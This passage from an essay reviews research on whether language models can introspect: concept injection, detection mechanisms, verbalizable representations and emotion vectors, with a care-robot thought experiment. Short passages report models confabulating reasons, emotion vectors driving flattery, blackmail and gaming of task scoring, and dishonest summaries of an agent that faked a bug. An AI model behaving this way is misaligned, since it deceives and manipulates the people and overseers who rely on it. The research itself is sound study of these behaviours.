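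Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). According to Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they showed that a model predicts other models better the more closely those models resemble it. A model resembles itself most, and they found that models predicted themselves no better than this resemblance would explain. Similarly, a woman might predict her identical twin's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her twin's mind. These results do not directly conflict with those of Binder and colleagues, who used larger models and fine-tuned them for the task. But resemblance could explain any case where a model predicts itself better than other models do.

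Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, discuss another explanation, which Binder and colleagues had already acknowledged. A model asked how it would answer a question could process that question as if it had actually been asked, and report the result. This uses the model's own weights, which outsiders lack, but does not require the model to represent any of its states.

Both explanations also apply to newer evidence. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning them. The tasks included predicting a particular word in their own next answer and working out which of several paraphrased questions had produced one of their answers. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but this advantage could come from self-knowledge or from each model resembling itself more than other models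 do.

In another task from Naphade and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without first reasoning in text, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may have been thinking harder about the dilemma rather than about itself.

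A model may be able to solve a task from the text alone, even when researchers built the task from the model's activations. Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced, showed a model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match the model's accuracy using only the representations of the words before the network had processed them. When they chose a pattern of activations unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

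### Injecting a concept

The other kind of test avoids such clues by keeping the text fixed. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tried it on nine of the company's Claude models.

To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he asked a model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before it answered. He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers called a concept vector, *v*. Next, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its answer:

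*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* stands for the activations the model would otherwise have had, and *α* is the strength of the injection. The question was the same with and without an injection.

Lindsey attributes introspective awareness to a model only if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
- **Grounding.** It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would lead to a different description.
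- **Internality.** The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register that it has a thought about bread, and not merely have an impulse to write "bread".

The wording of the question matters for the last criterion. A model asked what it is thinking about can begin "I am thinking about" and let the injection supply the next word. To report an injected thought before it has mentioned the injected concept, such as bread, the model needs an internal signal that differs between injection trials and ordinary ones. Lindsey regards such a report as only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

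Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models tested, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. To count as a success, the model had to say it detected an injected thought before using the concept word, name the right concept, and give a coherent answer. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its output. In one failed trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

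An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect an injection only because that lets it talk about the concept. Lindsey therefore told it that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials. It did worse when he left out the original explanation of the experiment and only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with 2 of 50 answers suggesting introspective awareness.

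In another experiment, he tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to introspect. He gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. But if he injected the "bread" vector while the model processed the original sentence, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared did not have this effect, nor did injecting an unrelated concept beforehand. The model therefore seems to check whether its earlier activations fit the word. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the kind of control that the working definition of introspection requires, because the check helps the model disown text it did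 not produce.

### Detecting without identifying

Outside researchers cannot inject vectors into Claude, so they use models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two of the largest such models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, and scored detection and naming separately.

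| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The percentages leave out incoherent answers. Lindsey's 20 per cent counts only trials in which the model named the right concept, so it should be compared with the second row. The absence of false alarms in 30 trials is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate than it looks, because a model with a true rate of nearly 10 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none.

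Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to agree. At many layers, injections made the models as likely to claim that *another* model had received an injection as to claim that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the models made this claim much more often about themselves. Even at the layer where Qwen's detection rate peaked, injections of one strength led it to claim on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree on 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have detected an injection more often than it did either of these things, so a tendency to agree does not explain all of its detections.

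The models' most common wrong guess about the injected concept was "apple", which made up about 75 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21 per cent of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. A model with partial access to the injected concept should have produced related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

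Three further experiments support separating detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept word before they asked their question. This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen still detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in a middle or late layer. In the third, Qwen gave wrong names after about 12 words and right ones after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

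They conclude that detection does not depend on the content of the injection. The model detects that something has happened and then has to say what it was. Injecting a vector for bread makes the model more likely to talk about bread, so if the injection continues for long enough, the model may say the right word without having recognised the concept. Otherwise it defaults to a common word. If so, even in some of Lindsey's successes, the model would have detected the injection but named the concept because the injection made that word more likely.

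### Where does detection come from?

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection signal through Gemma3-27B, a smaller open model. They found two groups of features, or patterns in the network's activity that tend to have a consistent role. "Gate" features in later layers favour the answer "no". "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to an injection and suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "yes".

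Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates. This fits the idea that detection does not depend on content. It also suggests that the content is mostly lost between the early layers, which respond differently to bread and to justice, and the decision to answer yes. Macar and colleagues also found that naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

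A model does not acquire this ability just by learning to predict text. Before fine-tuning, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42 per cent of trials without one and on about 40 per cent of trials with one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, saved at successive stages of training. The model still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart after fine-tuning on examples of good answers. It first did so after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

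Macar and colleagues then varied this training. The detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points after standard preference training, but was 14 points below it when they trained the model only on the preferred answers. The ability didn't depend on any particular subject matter in the preference pairs, so the model cannot have learned it only from texts about introspection.

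Fine-tuning can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In signal detection terms, the change might have made the model more sensitive, or just lowered its criterion for reporting a detection. A lower criterion alone could explain both increases if the true false-alarm rate was originally about 1 in 1,000, which an experimenter could easily mistake for zero. Either way, a model's denial that it detects anything is weak evidence that it has no relevant signal.

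Direct training can improve detection further. Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to the model and improved detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with almost no extra false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2026) also describes training models to detect injections. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), those models did not necessarily resist the influence of the injections they detected. Training a model to detect injections may therefore not help it control their effects. Singh and colleagues add that training may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity.

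### Do the reports track more than something unusual?

Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests show privileged access, but they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Every task a language model performs depends on its activations. For example, a model uses its representation of a film review to judge whether the review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Detecting an injection could be similar. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would detect many injections, but Singh and colleagues would not call it self-monitoring.

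Singh and colleagues also point out that Lindsey's trials cannot show whether a model detects the injection itself or only that its state is unusual, because every injection also makes the state unusual. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the models were then asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no manipulation.

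This is good evidence that these models do not recognise injections as injections, but it does not show that their reports are unrelated to their internal states. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so "my state is unusual" could be true in both conditions. And on injection trials, the text contains no sign of the injection, so whatever the model detects must be internal. Under Kammerer and Frankish's definition, a usable signal that one's current state is unusual could count as introspection, even if it carries no information about the cause. Singh and colleagues set a higher standard, which they say a model would not meet even if it could tell the two manipulations apart.

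Zou and colleagues designed a task with these objections in mind. They gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and only the first token of its answer counted, so it could not learn anything from its own output. The models located the injection on 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten positions. When nothing had been injected, two of the models answered "none" on nearly 90 per cent of trials, but the third wrongly named a position on 37 per cent. The test also favoured the models, because it used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

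Zou and colleagues traced the models' answers to two groups of attention heads, which are components that move information from one token's position to another's. A group of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" help select which position. When the researchers redirected the router heads towards a different token, the models most often reported that token. When they copied the gate heads' output from a trial with an injection into a trial without one, the models reported an injection more often.

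This last result resembles changing the delivery robot's confidence estimate but not its plan. The gate heads carry a signal about the model's state, and the signal can be wrong. This goes beyond what Lindsey's experiment could show and partly meets the demand for a separate second-order process. But the signal might be as simple as the rule about unusually large activations. Zou and colleagues argue against one version of this possibility by showing that random vectors of the same size do not let the models locate an injection. They also replaced a candidate token with the concept word, without any injection, and the models rarely located it. But an odd word is a much weaker manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed, so the confusion that Singh and colleagues found could still occur.

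It is unclear how much we should conclude from a model's ability to locate an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence among nine, using the activations of OLMo 3 32B just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. At one setting, the classifier reached 98 per cent early in pretraining, when the model was still guessing. By the end of pretraining, the classifier reached 99 per cent and the model 90 per cent. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier reached 37 per cent.

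The architecture alone therefore leaves a trace of where an injection occurred, and much of what the model learns is how to report that trace. The injections were also large, four times the typical size of the activations. When Rubin and colleagues injected at a slightly later layer, the fully pretrained model's accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent. Success at this task does not suggest that a model could detect a subtler feature of its own processing, such as why it preferred one answer to another.

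These results also complicate the claim that the ability depends on preference training, since this model located injections without it. A model picking one of nine sentences only has to find the strongest trace, whereas a model answering yes or no has to decide whether any trace is strong enough. Preference training may help mainly with that decision.

### Could training make models better introspectors than people?

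The philosopher Robert Long proposed in 2023 that developers train language models to introspect. As Comșa and Shanahan describe his argument, models already have a rudimentary form of introspection because they can estimate their own uncertainty, but their self-reports are unreliable because developers train them to reproduce human text rather than describe themselves accurately. Training them to predict their own internal states could correct this. In a related proposal, Ethan Perez and Long suggested training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, hoping they would also become more accurate on questions nobody can check, such as whether they are conscious.

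Comșa and Shanahan worry that Long's proposal would produce evidence of a "mysterious" faculty, because nobody could trace how the model's states cause its reports. The worry is serious because a model that accurately answers questions we can check may have learned a shortcut that fails on questions we can't. Rubin and colleagues cite a finding by Tang and colleagues that accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information correlated with it. Training the model on cases where the researchers had changed the signal reduced this reliance, which suggests that Long's proposal should include such cases as well as ordinary examples.

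Lindsey reports that Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. An outsider could not have learned the weights from the prompt. But Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about how they decide, as a person remembers that she dislikes crowds, instead of observing a decision as they made it. The working definition includes such standing states, provided the model represents them in a form it can use.

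Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, go further than Long. They reject five objections to machine introspection, including the arguments that models only mimic language, that reinforcement learning distorts their self-reports, and that models deny having an inner life. They suggest that models could eventually introspect more reliably than people, because their superior processing and pattern recognition may let them develop more sophisticated theories of mind.

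Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse made it much better at detecting injections, which supports their point about denials. But a better theory of mind helps only if there is good evidence to apply it to. In the temperature experiment, the models had a reasonable theory of how temperature affects writing but still performed no better than chance, because they had only the text to go on. A model that combined its general knowledge with reliable signals from its activations might outperform people at some kinds of self-knowledge. But the models in these experiments usually failed to identify even a concept that a researcher had injected into their activations.

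### Language models on the map

Three of the abilities in these experiments can be placed on Kammerer and Frankish's map, at least roughly.

| Ability | Input | Output | Flexibility | Repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging temperature from one's own text | Indirect | Conceptual | Moderate | High or low temperature |
| Detecting an injection | Direct | Close to nonconceptual | Low | Usual or unusual, and sometimes where |
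| Recognising an unintended word | Direct | Unclear | Low | Intended or unintended |

The first row is close to theory of mind applied by the whole person, although temperature is a setting and not obviously a mental state. I have called the flexibility in this row moderate because a model could adjust its method if the prompt contained better information about what high temperatures do.

Detecting an injection is closer to inner sense, because a change in activations affects the answer within a few layers. The model reports the result in words, but the underlying signal seems to vary by degree and to have few parts that could recombine. A prompt can direct the model to look for injections, but the model cannot change how the detector works. Retraining by developers does not count as flexibility, just as it did not for the warehouse robot. The repertoire includes none of the five features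 that Kammerer and Frankish take from human introspection. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, it does not include naming the injected concept, even if a model can describe its other states in words.

The third ability worked best when Lindsey injected at a different layer, just over halfway through the network, so it probably belongs to a separate device. In the notation from earlier, a model like Opus 4.1 might have the form u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂}, where D₁ detects unusual activity and D₂ checks words against earlier activations. Nobody has shown that the two are coordinated, so u is probably low. I left self-prediction out of the table because a model that predicts its answer by simulating it may not represent any current state.

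It is also uncertain whether an injected pattern is similar enough to a thought for the definition to apply. The vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, but the model did not arrive at the vector by reading or reasoning, and the vector may lack the connections an ordinary thought would have.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people have a genuine reaction but make up the explanation for it. Qwen's "apple" is a good example of confabulation, since it is a common answer to a question the model cannot answer from its own states. Lindsey's experiment with the unintended word fits the comparison even more closely. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" and explained why the sentence had made it think of bread, much as the shoppers explained their choice of stockings.

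But people and models seem to lack different information. A shopper knew which stockings she preferred, but not what caused her preference. Qwen could often detect that something had caused a disturbance in its processing, but usually could not tell what it had been made to think about.

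## Must AI that talks to people use human mental concepts?

When Qwen guessed "apple" for an injected concept, it used a familiar human word for a state it had not identified. Better access to its own states would prevent this mistake only if human words fit those states. Kammerer and Frankish expect that AI systems designed to interact with people, such as care robots, will in any case need "mental concepts close to our own".

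Browning and Veit's *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs* supports this by asking what kind of introspection would be worth having in a machine, given its purpose. Social communication is one of many goals that shaped human minds, but it can be the whole purpose of a care robot. Human minds largely took shape in response to social problems, so a robot that faces the same problems could plausibly introspect in similar ways. Browning and Veit add that social robots will plausibly have to use their access to their own mental states when they predict what people will do by treating them as agents who act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

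Neither paper explains what using a concept involves, and the claim is much easier to defend on some readings than on others.

### Three readings of the claim

Suppose a care robot helps residents of a nursing home out of bed. Before each lift, its controller uses camera images and grip readings to compute *r*, an estimate of how likely the lift is to fail. If *r* is too high, the robot stops and plans a different lift.

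The speech claim is that this robot must talk about itself in human mental terms, with sentences such as "I'm worried that you'll slip". The translation claim is that it must be able to convert its own states into such terms, so that it says "worried" because *r* is high. The self-representation claim is that it must also represent its states to itself in those terms and use these representations to control what it does. Four possible designs show how one claim could be true without another.

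| Design | Speaks in mental terms | Translates its states | Represents its states to itself in mental terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "I'm worried" at every stop, whatever the cause | Yes | No | No |
| Says "I'm worried" when *r* is high, but stops because of *r* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records "I am worried" when *r* is high, says so, and stops because of the record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lights an amber lamp when *r* is high | No | No | No |

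The statement made by the robot in the second row depends on the robot's state and may well be accurate. But if an engineer deleted the statement or translated it into Portuguese, the robot would lift residents exactly as before. A robot can therefore translate its states into human mental terms when it speaks, without using those terms to regulate itself.

Kammerer and Frankish similarly point out that when two people describe their mental states differently, the difference may lie in the states themselves, in how they introspect, or in something that comes after introspection, such as their background beliefs or command of the language. In the second design, the concept of worry enters only after introspection. An engineer could tell the second design from the third by changing the stored word and leaving *r* alone, since only the robot in the third row would then behave differently.

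### Lamps and percentages

The amber lamp is a counterexample to the speech claim. It is a self-report because it shows a nurse something about the robot's internal state, and she could learn what it means in a minute. Drivers learn to read dashboard lights the same way, without anyone translating them into beliefs and feelings.

A number can be more useful than a mental term. A nurse can tell which of two robots to help first if their screens show a 12 per cent and a 60 per cent risk of a failed lift, but not if both say "I'm worried". The read-out describes the lift rather than the robot's mind, though it also shows her what the robot has estimated. The robot could similarly announce its intentions by displaying "Next: turn towards the chair".

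Animals can also report on themselves without words. Browning and Veit describe pigs that learned to press a lever to indicate whether they were anxious. They could do this whether the cause was a drug, an unfamiliar object or an expected electric shock. The researchers use the concept of anxiety to interpret the lever presses, but the presses are informative whether or not the pigs have that concept.

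Lamps and percentages have limits. A resident with dementia may be unable to learn a new code, and may ask questions the display's designer did not foresee. Some explanations are also hard to give without mental terms. Suppose the robot switches on the light because it has wrongly classified her as awake. It cannot explain this by saying that she was awake, because she wasn't. It could say "My record of you was wrong", which avoids the word "think" but still requires the idea that one of its states can misrepresent the world. So a robot that explains its mistakes may need part of the structure of human mental concepts, even if it does not need the vocabulary.

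### What social design supports

Browning and Veit's argument is stronger for translation than for self-representation. A care robot clearly needs concepts for residents' minds, since it has to know that one woman wants water and another mistakenly believes it is morning. They suggest that it would understand residents partly by drawing on its own mind. This works where the robot resembles a person. For instance, it can work out that a resident has overlooked her cup, because it too misses objects outside its field of view. But if it has nothing comparable to grief or nausea, it would have to learn about them from how people behave and what they say, much as a doctor learns about illnesses she has never had. A robot could therefore have detailed concepts for other minds without ever applying them to itself.

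A better argument starts from how residents see the robot. Browning and Veit argue that people regularly switch between the design stance and the intentional stance with social robots. A resident who sees the robot reach for her cup may conclude that it wants to take her tea away. To avoid upsetting her, the robot has to represent that she believes it wants the cup. It then applies a human mental concept to itself, though only as part of a belief it attributes to her. To correct her, it also has to check whether any of its current goals amounts to wanting the cup. This requires translating its goals into human terms, but the goals that control its arm can still be in some other format.

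An engineer might still save effort by having the robot apply its concepts of people's minds to itself, much as children do on Gopnik's theory. But these concepts come with expectations that may not hold for a machine. If the robot classified a low battery as tiredness, it might predict that it would become irritable, or that a short rest without a charger would help.

We also can't infer how a robot represents itself from how well it talks about itself. Browning and Veit warn that an AI system could match human performance on tests of introspection and still work very differently inside. Researchers have to examine a system's internal states to find out what format it uses to represent itself.

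### What language models hold in words

Our care robot's controller is separate from its speech system. A language model uses the same network to reason and to produce words, so the vocabulary it learns for talking to people might also shape its internal representations.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that a model is in a position to put into words. Suppose that a small change to the activations at one layer makes the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. If it does so on average across many unrelated texts, the change corresponds to a general readiness to say "spider". To measure this readiness, they used the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer, ℓ, changes slightly. They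 averaged it over later positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*_ℓ. For activations *h* at that layer, the scores of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary are

scores = *W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*)

Here *W* is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and "norm" is the rescaling it applies first. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that the activations dispose the model to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. It gives each token a vector at each layer. They use the term "J-space" for the patterns that can be made by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

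The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but it has a large influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built concept vectors much as Lindsey had, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they swapped the J-space parts of two concepts, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the remainders instead, scaled to the same size, it did so on 5 per cent. That effect vanished when they prevented the remainder from changing the J-space at later layers.

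The same patterns affect reasoning that never appears in the text. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were swapped, the model answered 6. This resembles the engineer's test of changing the stored word and watching the behaviour. By that test, these verbal patterns are part of the model's working states, not just a translation for the user.

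Much of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, including many patterns that track syntax and other low-level features of the text. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's "Spanish" and "French" vectors while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed the answer. So the model can act on information that is not in verbal form, and put it into that form when it needs to answer a question.

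This is only weak evidence for the self-representation claim, because most of the words in these experiments are about the world. A representation of a spider is a first-order state, whatever its format. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether J-space patterns ever represent the model's other states or are only first-order representations in an accessible form. Some of the words describe mental activity. The J-space contained "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", as well as "orange", while Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting and followed an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. But the instruction may have primed those words, since mentioning a concept could prime it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it.

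The model also uses mental vocabulary in the J-space when describing others. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word vectors across a range of layers while the model described its stream of consciousness. It still wrote fluently, but in a more detached and mechanical style. Its style changed in the same way when it described an imaginary person opening a letter from someone who had been silent for years. The removal seems to have affected how the model writes about experience in general.

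Training a model to talk to people changes what it represents internally. After this training, but not before, the assistant's likely reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message. Another experiment tested whether training a model to say something changes its behaviour even when it doesn't say it. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted records of tasks partway through, added a request to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested it without the request on 27 tasks where it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had faked a software bug. The average dishonesty of its summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word vectors related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22.

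So an AI can speak in certain terms without thinking in them, but training a single network to speak in those terms can also lead it to think in them. The terms in this experiment were mostly ethical, such as "honest" and "transparent", but training a model to describe itself as worried or curious might have the same effect. If so, an engineer who wants a care robot to use human words only for translation would have reason to keep its speech separate from its controller.

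The lens may also exaggerate how verbal these models are. It assigns one vector to each token, so it can find only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", the term for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, appears as two words, and some read-outs make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model's workspace may contain more than the J-space. They suggest that words have a privileged role because a language model can only produce tokens, and predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual component. By the same reasoning, a care robot that acts with its arms might represent much of what it works with as movements and positions.

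### Do emotion words fit?

Emotions are a harder test than spiders, because a care robot that says it is worried seems to describe its own state. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 English emotion words, with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and then filtered out patterns also common in emotionally neutral text.

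The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Their activity changed when X in the message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain" went from a safe dose to a dangerous one, even though only the number was different.

They also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read roughly half of the activities raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by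 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen over another would then be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile".

This result depends on the intervention. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that successfully classifying emotions from a model's activations shows only that the activations contain the information. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses may or may not change the output.

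If the point of the intentional stance is prediction, a word like "blissful" fits the state it labels to the extent that the predictions people make from it come true. Someone told that a model is in a hostile state would correctly expect it to like most proposals less. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors also influence how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or games the scoring of a task. They call these patterns functional emotions because the patterns lead the model to act as a person with that emotion might, and they add that this does not imply subjective experience.

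Other predictions fail. Someone who hears that a colleague is anxious expects the anxiety to last for a while and to belong to the colleague. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a story character's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that would amount to an emotional state of the assistant, though the model can access earlier emotion representations. A model that said "I've been anxious since this morning" could therefore mislead its listener even if its "anxious" vector had been active several times that day.

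A label can also be too broad. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages used to check the method, including one about a break-in and one about a colleague who stole credit for the user's work. Sofroniew and colleagues link this to the assistant's tendency to respond with empathy. "About to be sympathetic" might be a better label than "loving", since it doesn't suggest affection for a frightened stranger.

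Words of degree are also hard to compare across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors worked in the expected direction in all nine models tested. But at similar steering strengths, the measure of calm rose by 17 in a version of Llama-3.2 and by 1,337 in a version of Gemma-3. Much of this variation came from how unevenly each model's activations are spread across directions, not from how strongly it represents emotion. If each model converted its own number into "slightly calm" or "extremely calm" on a shared scale, comparing those descriptions would be meaningless.

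Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of English words, so their method could not discover a state that English has no word for. A list in another language might have produced different vectors. Kammerer and Frankish note that cultures may classify emotions differently even if they all share a core psychology of belief and desire. Some linguists claim that "want", "think", "know" and "feel" have equivalents across languages but that "experience" does not. Even if a robot needed human mental concepts, someone would still have to decide which humans' concepts it should use.

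### Making new words

If no existing word fits a state, developers could create one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, without changing anything else in it. A language model represents each token in its input as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers gave the new word a copy of the embedding of a word with little meaning, then adjusted the copy until a request for "a [new word] answer" made the model reply in a single sentence.

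Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model for synonyms of its new word, expecting perhaps "short" or "brief". Among others, it suggested "lack". They call this a machine-only synonym, a word that has the relevant effect on the model although people see no connection. So a model can explain itself in English while using an English word in a sense no English speaker would recognise.

This new word stood for a style of answer, but developers could try the same approach with an internal state. Suppose our care robot often enters a state in which its cameras and grip sensors disagree and it has little time to resolve the conflict. Its developers could call this state "grelling" and train the speech module to use the word only then. Nurses would learn its meaning from what the robot does next, just as people who had never studied networks learned what "buffering" meant. The word would avoid the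 false suggestions of "worried", but newcomers wouldn't understand it at first. Developers would also have to check that the robot and the nurses were using it in the same way, since "lack" shows how much their uses could differ.

### Leaving the translation to a decoder

A robot could also keep its own vocabulary while a separate system translates its activations into English. Gurnee and colleagues describe several such decoders. In one approach, researchers copy an activation into a prompt that asks the model to describe it. In another, they train a second system to answer questions about activations. In a third, they convert activations into text and then try to reconstruct the activations from the text alone.

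Unlike the Jacobian lens, these decoders can express relations and ideas that need several words. They also take more computation to run, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may confabulate. A system trained to answer in fluent English will tend to give a fluent answer even when it has little evidence for it. Reconstruction offers a partial check, because a description that omits important information should make the original activations harder to recover. But the two halves of the system are trained together, so they could come to use ordinary words as a private code, such as "lack" to mean brevity. The reconstruction would then succeed even though the description misled human readers.

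A care robot with a decoder could satisfy the translation claim without having any human mental concepts of its own, unless we count the decoder as part of the robot. If the decoder's English output went only to the nurse's screen, the robot would not use it to control itself.

### When no word fits

A translator that must always choose a human word will sometimes choose a wrong one, and may seem confident when it does. Suppose the care robot's speech module describes each state by its uncertainty and urgency, each from 0 to 1, and must choose one of three words.

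| | Uncertainty | Urgency | Squared distance from the robot's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| "Calm" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| "Unsure" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.13 |
| *The robot's state* | *0.1* | *0.9* | |

The robot is almost certain that a resident is about to fall, so its uncertainty is low and its urgency is high. None of the words fits this state well, but "worried" is the closest, so the robot says it is worried. A nurse could reasonably take this to mean that the robot isn't sure what is happening, and check the camera images before going to the bed.

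Adding a percentage may make the problem worse. Suppose the module scores each word at minus ten times its squared distance, then turns the scores into probabilities as a language model does for its next token at a temperature of 1. It then gives "worried" 80 per cent, "calm" 20 per cent and "unsure" almost nothing. Because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, they show which available word fits best, not whether any fits well. If every word fitted worse and all three scores fell by the same amount, the percentages would stay the same. When no word is within a certain distance, the module could display "fall likely, act now" instead.

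The harm done by the wrong word depends on which of the earlier designs the robot has. If the word is only a translation, it may mislead the nurse, but the robot still acts on its original values and catches the resident. If the robot records that it is worried and acts on that record, it may stop to take another camera reading, as it would if it were really uncertain.

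## Do agents that talk to each other need human mental concepts?

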